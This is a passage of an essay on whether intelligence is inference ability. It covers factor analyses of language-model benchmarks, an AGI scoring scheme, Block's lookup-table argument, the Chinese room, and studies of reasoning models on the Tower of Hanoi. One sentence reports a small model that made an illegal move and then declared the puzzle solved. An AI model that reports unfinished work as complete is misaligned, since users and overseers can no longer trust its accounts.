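Gustafsson's finding doesn't show which of these theories is right, because both the investment theory and process overlap theory predict a loading of 1. Only the investment theory gives inference the leading role. If process overlap theory is right, attention and working memory explain both reasoning and much of the other abilities, so inference is not the fundamental ability. If mutualism is right, reasoning and other abilities help each other develop.

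The American psychologist Howard Gardner went further in 1983 and argued that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily ones. His theory fits cases like Henry Molaison's, in which brain damage destroyed one ability and spared others. But it does not easily explain why scores on linguistic, mathematical and spatial tests correlate, which is the pattern Spearman found. It is more plausible for musical and bodily skills, which ordinary intelligence tests mostly leave out. Abilities that depend on separate parts of the brain can still correlate across people, as arm length and leg length do.

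### A general factor in language models

g describes differences between the members of a population, so there is no such thing as the g factor of a single person or machine. It can also miss something that every member needs. People can't solve puzzles without oxygen, but if everyone has enough of it, oxygen explains none of the differences in their scores. In the same way, if all language models reasoned equally well, reasoning would be invisible to factor analysis, however much they relied on it.

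Language models do differ from one another, and researchers have analysed their benchmark scores as psychologists analyse people's test scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies this method but warns that the analogy is mathematical rather than cognitive. The results resemble Spearman's but are stronger. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The figure was almost 70 per cent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which also kept two smaller factors. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, and found that the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

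These figures may be high because the models differ so much in overall quality. If children aged five to fifteen all took the same tests, their scores would correlate very strongly, because the older children would do better at everything. Newer models likewise tend to beat older ones at everything. Krakauer therefore repeated the analysis using how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so release date explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

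Size could explain more. A large model usually beats a small one released in the same month, so correcting for the date doesn't remove the difference. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the largest factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. That study also found a separate factor for reasoning. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text and developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Any of these could produce a general factor without reasoning being its source.

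A better test would be to improve the models' reasoning and see whether their other abilities also improve. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 was a rough version of this test. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that a second factor had appeared, which separated deep search for an answer from broad recall. If so, reasoning had improved faster than some other abilities, which counts against the claim that reasoning is the core of general ability. But the later group contained only four models, and some of them scored close to full marks on the easier benchmarks, which weakens correlations by leaving little variation in the scores.

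*AGC-Bench* (2026) compared 83 models in six creative domains and found a single factor that accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation. When the analysis removed differences in fluid reasoning, one factor still accounted for 76.8 per cent. This small drop suggests that the creative tasks do not correlate mainly because they all require reasoning. However, the measure of reasoning may have been imperfect and removed only part of its influence.

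Some psychologists doubt that these scores measure intelligence. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a new goal, and argue that success on tasks a system has trained for is only achievement or expertise. They concluded that the evidence at the time pointed to artificial achievement rather than artificial intelligence. Models have since learned unfamiliar games and proved open conjectures, so there is now much stronger evidence that they have achieved new goals.

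Gignac and Szodorai also describe AGI as a reflection of the shared variation in AI systems' performance. This is a poor definition of what any one system has achieved, because adding a hundred very weak models to a study would strengthen the general factor without changing the best model.

### Ten abilities, weighted equally

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" but gave no definition or test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. A year earlier, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to make such claims checkable. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts human tests of ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a system must score 100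 to be AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

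On-the-spot reasoning covers deduction, induction, planning, understanding other people's mental states, and working out unstated rules from feedback. It corresponds roughly to fluid intelligence, which Gustafsson equated with g, yet it makes up only a tenth of the score because Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. Its actual influence is greater, because reasoning also helps with mathematics and reading. Even so, a system with perfect on-the-spot reasoning could be far from AGI by this definition. GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning and 0 for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be very unusual in a healthy adult.

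*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth scores 90, though the missing ability might prevent it from doing most jobs. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of 0 and hide GPT-5's gains. The objection applies only to totals between 0 and 100, since a system can't reach 100 without full marks for every ability.

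The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would score higher if software let it act as an agent, mostly because of better memory, but doubts it would reach full marks. The results for GPT-5 are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, some of which can keep notes and condense long histories.

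### Whether one number is enough

Anyone who adds up ten scores has to decide which abilities to include and how much each counts. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that every such decision is arbitrary, so general intelligence can't be a single quantity.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
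2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and an agent can do well in some and badly in others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to sort these goals and environments into types and give each type a weight.
4. Different weights give very different results, and where abilities correlate only weakly, any single number throws away a great deal of information.
5. Therefore no single number measures general intelligence without arbitrary choices.

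The definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, and few people would deny that abilities vary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people do badly in the deep sea and can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation. Judged by the tasks dolphins face, people would seem rather stupid. The claim about weights is also hard to dispute, since even Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

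The best reply is that the choice of weights may not matter much. Suppose two researchers each choose ten tests, with none in common, and add up the scores. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the two totals correlate at (100 × 0.5) / (10 + 90 × 0.5) = 0.91, so they would rank people in nearly the same order. This is why g scores from different sets of tests agree so well, and why a short IQ test can partly predict a person's other abilities. The weakest part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is their reliance on Gardner for the view that human abilities correlate poorly.

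But if every pair of tests correlates at only 0.1, the two totals correlate at 0.53, and the choice of tests matters a great deal. So the reply works for a population whose abilities correlate strongly, such as adults in one country or, judging by the factor analyses, language models, but not for one that includes people, octopuses, chess programs and self-driving cars. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They conclude that we can't infer from a model's high IQ score that it has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people, or from one bizarre mistake that it lacks them.

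GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so it ranks higher however we weight them. Comparing GPT-5 with a person is harder. The adult gets full marks by definition, but only because each ability is capped at 10 points. If the scale gave GPT-5 credit for knowing more facts than any adult, a heavy enough weight on knowledge would put it ahead. We can therefore often, but not always, say that one system is more intelligent than another. This is hardest when the two are good at different things.

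### Measuring generality without a population

Factor analysis can't measure the generality of one agent, because it needs a population to compare. José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-Test, and his colleagues proposed a measure in 2021 that uses only the agent's own results. They arrange tasks by difficulty and record the share that the agent solves at each level. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the resulting curve. H is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. They then calculate

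spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)), and generality = 1 / spread.

An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has no spread, and so has infinite generality. An agent that solves some hard tasks but fails easier ones has a larger spread, and so less generality. Two such agents can have the same capability.

| Agent | Ψ | H | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all tasks up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
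| Solves half the tasks up to difficulty 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Solves a tenth of the tasks up to difficulty 20 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.17 |

The last agent is a specialist like Deep Blue. Under the measure, a system can also be perfectly general but not very capable, such as an assistant that can do every simple task but no difficult ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and AI systems and found that generality and capability can vary separately.

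This measure doesn't depend on any assumption about what makes an agent general. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, build on it to argue that AI researchers should measure generality and stop looking for an inner property called intelligence. They point out that the models with the best ARC-AGI scores are not always the ones users prefer, but this is weak evidence because users may prefer a model for its style. Being able to measure generality without assuming an inner cause also doesn't show that there is no such cause. Similarly, a doctor can measure a fever without knowing that an infection caused it.

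The measure requires researchers to choose a difficulty scale instead of weights. They can base difficulty on features of the task, such as how many steps it takes, or on how many other agents fail at it, which makes the measure depend on a population again. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend's face is easy for most people but was very hard for computers until recently. An agent that seems general on a scale based on human difficulty may therefore seem specialised on one based on the computation each task requires.

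## Whether correct answers without inference count as intelligence

Measures of generality, like most of the definitions discussed so far, depend only on an agent's results, not on how it gets them. That would be a mistake if a machine could give correct answers without working anything out, which is already possible for a small part of chess.

### Perfect chess from a table

A chess endgame tablebase lists every position with only a few pieces left, together with the result if both sides play perfectly. To choose a move, a program looks up the positions that its legal moves lead to and picks the best one. It doesn't look any further ahead, yet it never makes a mistake. The tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. One version stores the roughly 424 trillion positions with exactly seven pieces in 18.4 terabytes. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, which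 is more than any person could plan.

Computers build these tables by working backwards. The program marks every position in which White has already given checkmate, then every position in which White can do so in one move, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to one of those, and so on. It does the same for Black's wins, and whatever remains is a draw. The program deduces each entry from the rules of chess and the earlier entries, so building the table takes an enormous amount of inference, but looking up a move in it takes almost none.

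Few people would call the program that looks up the moves intelligent, but this may be because it can do only one thing, which was McDermott's complaint about Deep Blue, rather than because it doesn't infer. To separate these explanations, we need to imagine a lookup table that covers every task.

### A stored reply for every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block described such a table in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block considered a stronger version of the idea behind the test. This version defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

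In Block's thought experiment, programmers write down every conversation two people could type in an hour where one of them always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the person's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and prints the fourth line from one of them.

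1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity, at least for an hour.
3. The machine is logically possible, because people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
4. The machine is not intelligent, because all it does is match text and copy out the next line.
5. Therefore intelligence is not just the capacity to reply sensibly. It also depends on how the replies come about.

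The table would have to store far more conversations than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Block started from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. A smaller table could store a single reply to each remark, so that only the person's 50 sentences would vary, but that still leaves 10^750 conversations.

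Block's conclusion gives the identity claim some support. The machine infers nothing about the subject of the conversation, and this seems to be why it strikes people as stupid. But Block did not equate intelligence with inference. He said only that the machine's information processing lacks "richness", which might have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He also described a machine that predicts what a person will say by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It infers a vast amount, though only about particles, and Block thought it was arguably unintelligent too. If he was right, inference isn't enough for intelligence unless it is about the right things. But intuitions are much less clear in this case. Block also said that a machine that simulated a person's neurons was arguably unintelligent, and later conceded that this went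 too far.

### Three replies to Block

One reply is that whoever wrote the table did the reasoning. Block agreed, and said that the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". One objection is that every program's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block answered that when his machine makes a pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun, whereas a machine with general methods of learning could find replies that nobody had put there. He compared his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that all his brilliant moves are theirs. On this reading, the correct answers still come from inference, and the thought experiment shows only that a machine can reuse the results. Block added that his machine would be just as unintelligent if the table had arisen by accident, so its lack of intelligence comes from how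 it works, not from its history.

Another reply is that the table could not exist, so our judgments about it carry little weight. Block answered that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold in every logically possible case, including physically impossible ones. This defends the third premise well but the fourth less well. Our sense that looking things up is unintelligent comes from phone books and tablebases, which are useless for any question they don't cover, and nobody has ever used a table that covers every question.

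In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a test of behaviour can still rule it out. He adds a condition to the definition of intelligence, which is that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Newell and Simon's view that intelligence averts exponential search suggests a similar condition. Block had replied that any such condition concerns the machine's insides, which is just what he wanted people to admit. Shieber answers that behaviour can reveal whether the machine meets the condition.

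His argument has two steps. The first shows that a sample of conversations is good evidence of a general capacity. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. Its chance of doing so in 75 of 100 randomly chosen conversations is below about 1 in 500, and its chance of doing so in 750 of 1,000 is below about 1 in 10^27.

Shieber estimates that the universe can hold at most 10^200 bits, which is too few for a machine to have this general capacity through memory alone. An English word carries about five bits, so there are roughly 2^(5n) different conversations of n words. This number passes 10^200 before n reaches 140, and people can speak 140 words in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, there would be too many 800-word conversations to store. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, adds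 that signals take time to cross a huge store, so the machine could keep up a conversation for at most about 27 seconds. If its store had a radius of one mile and held a terabit per cubic centimetre, it could do so for less than six seconds.

Shieber argues that Block hasn't shown that passing the Turing test is insufficient for intelligence, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it is sufficient. His calculation also explains why breadth is such important evidence. A program could play chess endgames with seven pieces perfectly by looking up each position in a table, so perfect play there doesn't show that it computes its moves. There are too many possible conversations to store in a table, so a machine that can talk sensibly about anything must be computing at least some of its replies.

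But this rules out only a machine that relies entirely on memory. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with simple tricks. For example, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking a stock question about them. Block thought a better hybrid might do as well as most people in a long test, since people get bored, misread sentences and ramble.

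Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns the difference between storing and computing into a measure. A system memorises a subject if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give. It knows the subject if a description of fixed length is enough for an unlimited number of answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't supply the answer to 13 × 12. The rules of long multiplication, by contrast, cover every pair of numbers. Choi's measure is

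intelligence density = log N / C,

where N is the number of independent answers and C is the length of the description in bits. A table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10^400 entries and a density of about 10^−400. For long multiplication, the density rises without limit as the numbers get longer. This makes a short arithmetic program supremely intelligent about arithmetic, so the measure separates knowing from memorising but, like the tablebase, leaves out breadth.

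### The Chinese room

Block's machine seems stupid because it does so little. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that a machine would lack understanding however much it did. He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man compares the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He later put the argument as three premises: programs work only on the form of symbols, minds have thoughts with meanings, and form alone isn't enough for meaning.

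Choi points out that the rulebook can't be another lookup table, though philosophers sometimes describe it as one. Someone could ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, and no finite book can list every sum, so the book has to contain a method of adding. Strictly, this argument works only if the number of possible questions is unlimited, but Shieber's numbers support much the same conclusion for a one-minute conversation. The room therefore computes its answers, so Block's reason for calling his own machine unintelligent doesn't apply to it.

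According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that he would be aware of any understanding that went on inside him, which the systems reply denies. People contain processes that they can't inspect or correct, such as the ones that make the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal. This weakens Searle's argument without showing that the system does understand. Choi complains that neither side has defined understanding, which leaves Searle free to reject any proposal as not *real* understanding.

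The question of whether the room infers anything is easier, because we can follow a single step. Suppose two messages in Chinese mean "If it rained last night, the streets are wet" and "It rained last night", and a third is a question about the streets. The man's rule is to find a message with two parts joined by certain characters, check whether another message matches the first part, and if so copy out the second. He therefore writes the characters for "The streets are wet". The theorem prover makes the same kind of valid step.

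By Boghossian's definition, the man hasn't inferred anything about the streets, because he doesn't take the rain to support his answer. He has inferred, in English, which characters the rule requires. On the looser account, in which inference is a move between representations guided by built-in rules, the room may have inferred something about the streets, provided that its symbols represent streets, which Searle disputes.

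Searle's Chinese room counts against equating intelligence with inference ability only if intelligence requires understanding and inference doesn't. If a step counts as inference only when its premises mean something to the system, Searle would deny that the room infers. If any reliable, rule-governed step from premises to a conclusion counts, the room is excellent at inference, and anyone who thinks intelligence requires understanding has to reject the equation. Most of the definitions that AI researchers use don't require understanding in Searle's sense, so the room could be intelligent by those definitions.

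### Recall and reasoning in language models

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that GPT-4 can seem "like a thought experiment come to life". GPT-4 can't be Block's machine, because the weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives, which is far too little space to store a reply for every possible conversation. But large models do store some examples from their training, so a model could be a hybrid that recalls the answers to familiar problems and does badly on the rest. A correct answer to a familiar problem doesn't show whether the model recalled it or worked it out. To test for this, researchers change the names and numbers in well-known problems, write new ones, or generate puzzles whose size they can vary.

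*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-disputed paper from Apple, used the last of these methods. The team first looked at the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Models scored lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, while people scored higher. The 2024 problems may have leaked into the models' training data, in which case part of the models' higher score that year was recall. Because the team couldn't tell whether this had happened, they turned to puzzles.

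The best-known puzzle in "The Illusion of Thinking" is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

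Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to reason at less length, though they were well within their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The team suggested that the web has fewer worked examples of the river puzzle, so the models had less to recall.

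*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote, made several objections, one of which was clearly right. The Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving the river puzzle with six or more pairs and a boat for three, although no solution exists. The team dropped those cases but noted that most models had already failed with three pairs.

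Lawsen also argued that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi but stopped because the list of moves was too long. When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This doesn't show whether the models reasoned or recalled the answer, because that program is a standard textbook exercise. The length of the list doesn't explain the failures either. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens a move, the solution for 8 disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made illegal moves long before they ran out of room, typically at around move 40 of 255.

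Lawsen also argues that small error rates add up over many moves when a single mistake spoils the whole answer, and this point deserves more weight. The table shows the chance of a flawless solution if each move is independently right 99 or 99.9 per cent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
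| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a model that got each move right 99 per cent of the time would seem to collapse at about 8 disks, which take 255 moves, even though it was reasoning the same way as with fewer disks. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in those 255 moves if they had to write them all down without touching the disks. But a constant error rate can't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

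Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves of the tower at a time, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar limit, roughly 7 to 8 disks, for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. In the river puzzle, however, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which a simple pattern solves at any size: one pair stays in the boat as the crew and ferries the other pairs over one by one. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, so the river puzzle's difficulty did not come from the length of the solution.

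*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests designed so that models can't have seen the answers, describes a failure that looks more like faulty recall. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 7 disks, a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It continued to move 63 and reported that the puzzle was solved. Solving it with 7 disks takes at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for 6 disks.

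Together, these studies suggest that the reasoning models of 2025 had some inference ability, since they could apply a simple rule to cases of any size, but were unreliable at keeping track of a changing position and at searching when few routes worked. Later evidence counts against the Apple team's stronger suggestion that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Later models have proved conjectures that nobody had proved before, so they can't have found the proofs in their training data. They have also learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to keep track of a changing position. These results don't guarantee that the models could write out 1,023 disk moves without a mistake, but they are much better evidence about inference than the Tower of Hanoi is.

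These models still rely heavily on stored knowledge, as chess grandmasters and mathematicians do. Recall counts against intelligence only when it replaces reasoning, as it does in a chess tablebase, which looks up precomputed results for endgame positions.

### Intelligence and experience

Shieber mentions an objection by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought consciousness was what Searle really found missing from the Chinese room. If so, the thought experiment may have little bearing on intelligence as AI researchers define it, because their main definitions are about rewards, skills and results, and none requires experience. Choi explicitly leaves consciousness aside as a separate question. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014) also leaves open whether such a system would have subjective experience, though Bostrom adds that the answer could matter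 a great deal for some moral questions.

The lookup table argument also applies to consciousness. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) observes that people judge one another to be conscious after an exchange of perhaps only a few seconds. A finite table could in principle produce the same exchange, so behaviour alone doesn't logically guarantee consciousness. Someone could answer, as Shieber does about intelligence, that the table would be impossibly large. But ruling out the table shows only that a machine computes its replies, not that it has any experience of doing so. Some kinds of inference may produce experience, but that claim needs separate evidence.

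Many philosophers think that a being has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, at least partly because it can have good or bad experiences. If they are right, neither a high nor a low score on any of these measures settles whether an AI system has moral status. A mouse, for example, can suffer even though it can't hold a conversation or prove a theorem.

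## Hypotheses, relevance and judgment

Searle doubted that a rule-following machine draws any conclusions about the world. The computer scientist Erik Larson accepts that machines infer, but argues that they can't do the kind of inference people rely on most. Other critics think machines lack a sense of relevance, or judgment, or wisdom. If intelligence requires one of these and it is something other than inference, the identity claim is false. But if it is a kind of inference that logic and statistics don't capture, the claim can still hold with a wider idea of inference.

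### Larson's argument from abduction

Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, describes human intelligence as a web of best guesses, which nobody has a clue how to program. A reviewer for the Independent Institute boils the book down to two premises and a conclusion. With the supporting steps added, the argument is:

1. AI researchers have mechanised deduction and induction.
2. Human-level intelligence requires abduction, because common sense and the understanding of language depend on it.
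3. Abduction is not a form of deduction or induction, or a mixture of the two.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction in any other way.
5. Therefore computers do not have human-level intelligence.

It is fair to say that researchers have mechanised deduction and induction, since theorem provers deduce and machine-learning programs generalise from data. Researchers have also built programs for abduction, so Larson has to explain why those programs don't count. Abductive logic programming, for example, dates from the 1980s and 1990s. A program might contain the rules "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "if a water main burst, the streets are wet". Given that the streets are wet, it works backwards and returns rain and a burst main as possible explanations. A Bayesian network adds probabilities. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of nights, a main bursts on 1 per cent, the two never coincide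 and nothing else wets the streets. If the streets are wet, the probability that it rained is then 30/31, or about 97 per cent.

According to The Next Web (2021), Larson regards the logic programs as a variant of deduction and the networks as a variant of induction, and calls the networks "abduction in name only". He has a point, because neither could suggest the street-cleaning truck unless someone had already put it in. Both only choose among the explanations they are given. Most modern philosophers call that abduction, but Peirce meant coming up with new explanations.

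The claim that intelligence requires abduction is convincing. Take the sentence "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councillors, but if we replace "feared" with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Both versions have the same grammar, so the reader has to guess which reading would explain the refusal. By 2019, language models were getting about 90 per cent of a standard set of such sentences right. They had learned from patterns in text, which Larson counts as induction. So either these sentences don't require abduction, or training on text can produce a substitute for it.

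In principle, a combination of deduction and induction is adequate for abduction, though the mathematician William Dembski, quoted in Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021), thinks Larson has shown that no combination is. Deduction alone isn't adequate, because wet streets don't logically imply rain. Induction alone isn't either if it only extends observed frequencies, because nobody had observed Neptune when Adams and Leverrier proposed it. But Solomonoff induction combines the two by working out what every possible hypothesis predicts and weighing them all against the evidence. Unlike people, it can't reach a promising hypothesis without going through all the others.

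The weakest step is from "nobody knows how to program abduction" to "computers don't have it". Nobody knows how to program most of what a language model does, because developers train models instead of writing their abilities by hand. Success is also hard to define. The Critic's *The limits of logic* reports that people define abduction as guesswork, speculation and intuition. With such a loose definition, a critic can always say that a machine made the wrong sort of guess.

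Even if Larson were right on every point, he would not have shown that intelligence is more than inference, because abduction is a kind of inference. His book comes close to defending the core claim, since it makes this kind of inference central to common sense. He later added learning to his definition of intelligence, but for separate reasons.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes ran into a related difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969, when they tried to prove in formal logic that one person could telephone another. They had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the directory, because their logic did not otherwise imply it. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts that an action might change, a program could need 100,000 statements about what stays the same.

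Logicians have largely solved this version. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that, for many purposes, a programmer can write one rule for each fact, listing the actions that change it. The program then assumes that no other action changes that fact. The example above would need about 1,000 rules.

Philosophers use the same name for a harder problem, which Daniel Dennett illustrated in 1984 with imaginary robots. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers then build a third robot that separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and the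 bomb goes off while it is still working through thousands of irrelevant ones.

The slow robots make only correct deductions, but they fail because they make unhelpful ones first, or too many. Their failure shows that intelligence takes more than drawing valid conclusions. It also requires choosing what to think about. McCarthy includes this choice in the heuristic part of intelligence, the search for useful conclusions. Anyone who counts that search as part of inference ability can say that these robots are bad at inference.

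### Fodor on relevance

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty was more fundamental than a shortage of time. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that anything people know may turn out to be relevant when they judge a hypothesis. For example, if you see wet streets and know that a marathon will pass through tomorrow, a cleaning truck becomes a more likely explanation, because cities clean the streets before big events. Someone listing in advance the facts relevant to wet streets would probably not have included the marathon.

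Fodor added that the merit of a hypothesis depends on everything else one believes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, an unseen planet was a better explanation than a mistake in Newton's law of gravity, because the law explained so much else. Mercury's orbit also departed from predictions, and Leverrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist. Newton's law was at fault, and Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for Mercury's orbit. The two inferences had the same form, so Leverrier could not have known from their form that one would succeed and the other fail.

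In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor turned this into an argument against the theory that all thinking is computation. A computer, as he understood it, responds to the structure of the symbols it is processing. Given "if A, then B" and "A", it writes "B", whatever else it has stored. But the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on what else is believed, since the same hypothesis can simplify one set of beliefs and complicate another. A program could examine all its beliefs together at every step, but the work would be impossible, since even a thousand beliefs form about 10^301 combinations.

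One reply is that people don't examine all their beliefs either. They use rules of thumb and miss connections, which is why good hypotheses can take decades to find. Fodor answered that people still have to pick a rule that suits the situation, and that doing so seems to require abduction again.

A better reply may come from how current language models work. For each new token, a model compares the current position with all earlier ones in the text and gives some more weight than others. It also uses a large share of its learned parameters at every step, so it doesn't need to look up facts one at a time. If a document mentions a marathon on page 2 and wet streets on page 50, the model can connect them without anyone having listed marathons as relevant to wet streets. So a computation can be sensitive to a great deal of information at once, but we can learn only from experience with such systems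 whether it gives each fact the weight it deserves.

Fodor was asking how people manage to infer so well, not arguing that intelligence is something beyond inference. If he was right, human inference is still inference, but it isn't the kind of computation he described.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Larson's and Fodor's arguments both suggest that computers should do badly at problems that require a new idea from an unexpected source. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good test because mathematicians had said beforehand that it would need such an idea. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted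 proof might come in 2050. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI, Claude.

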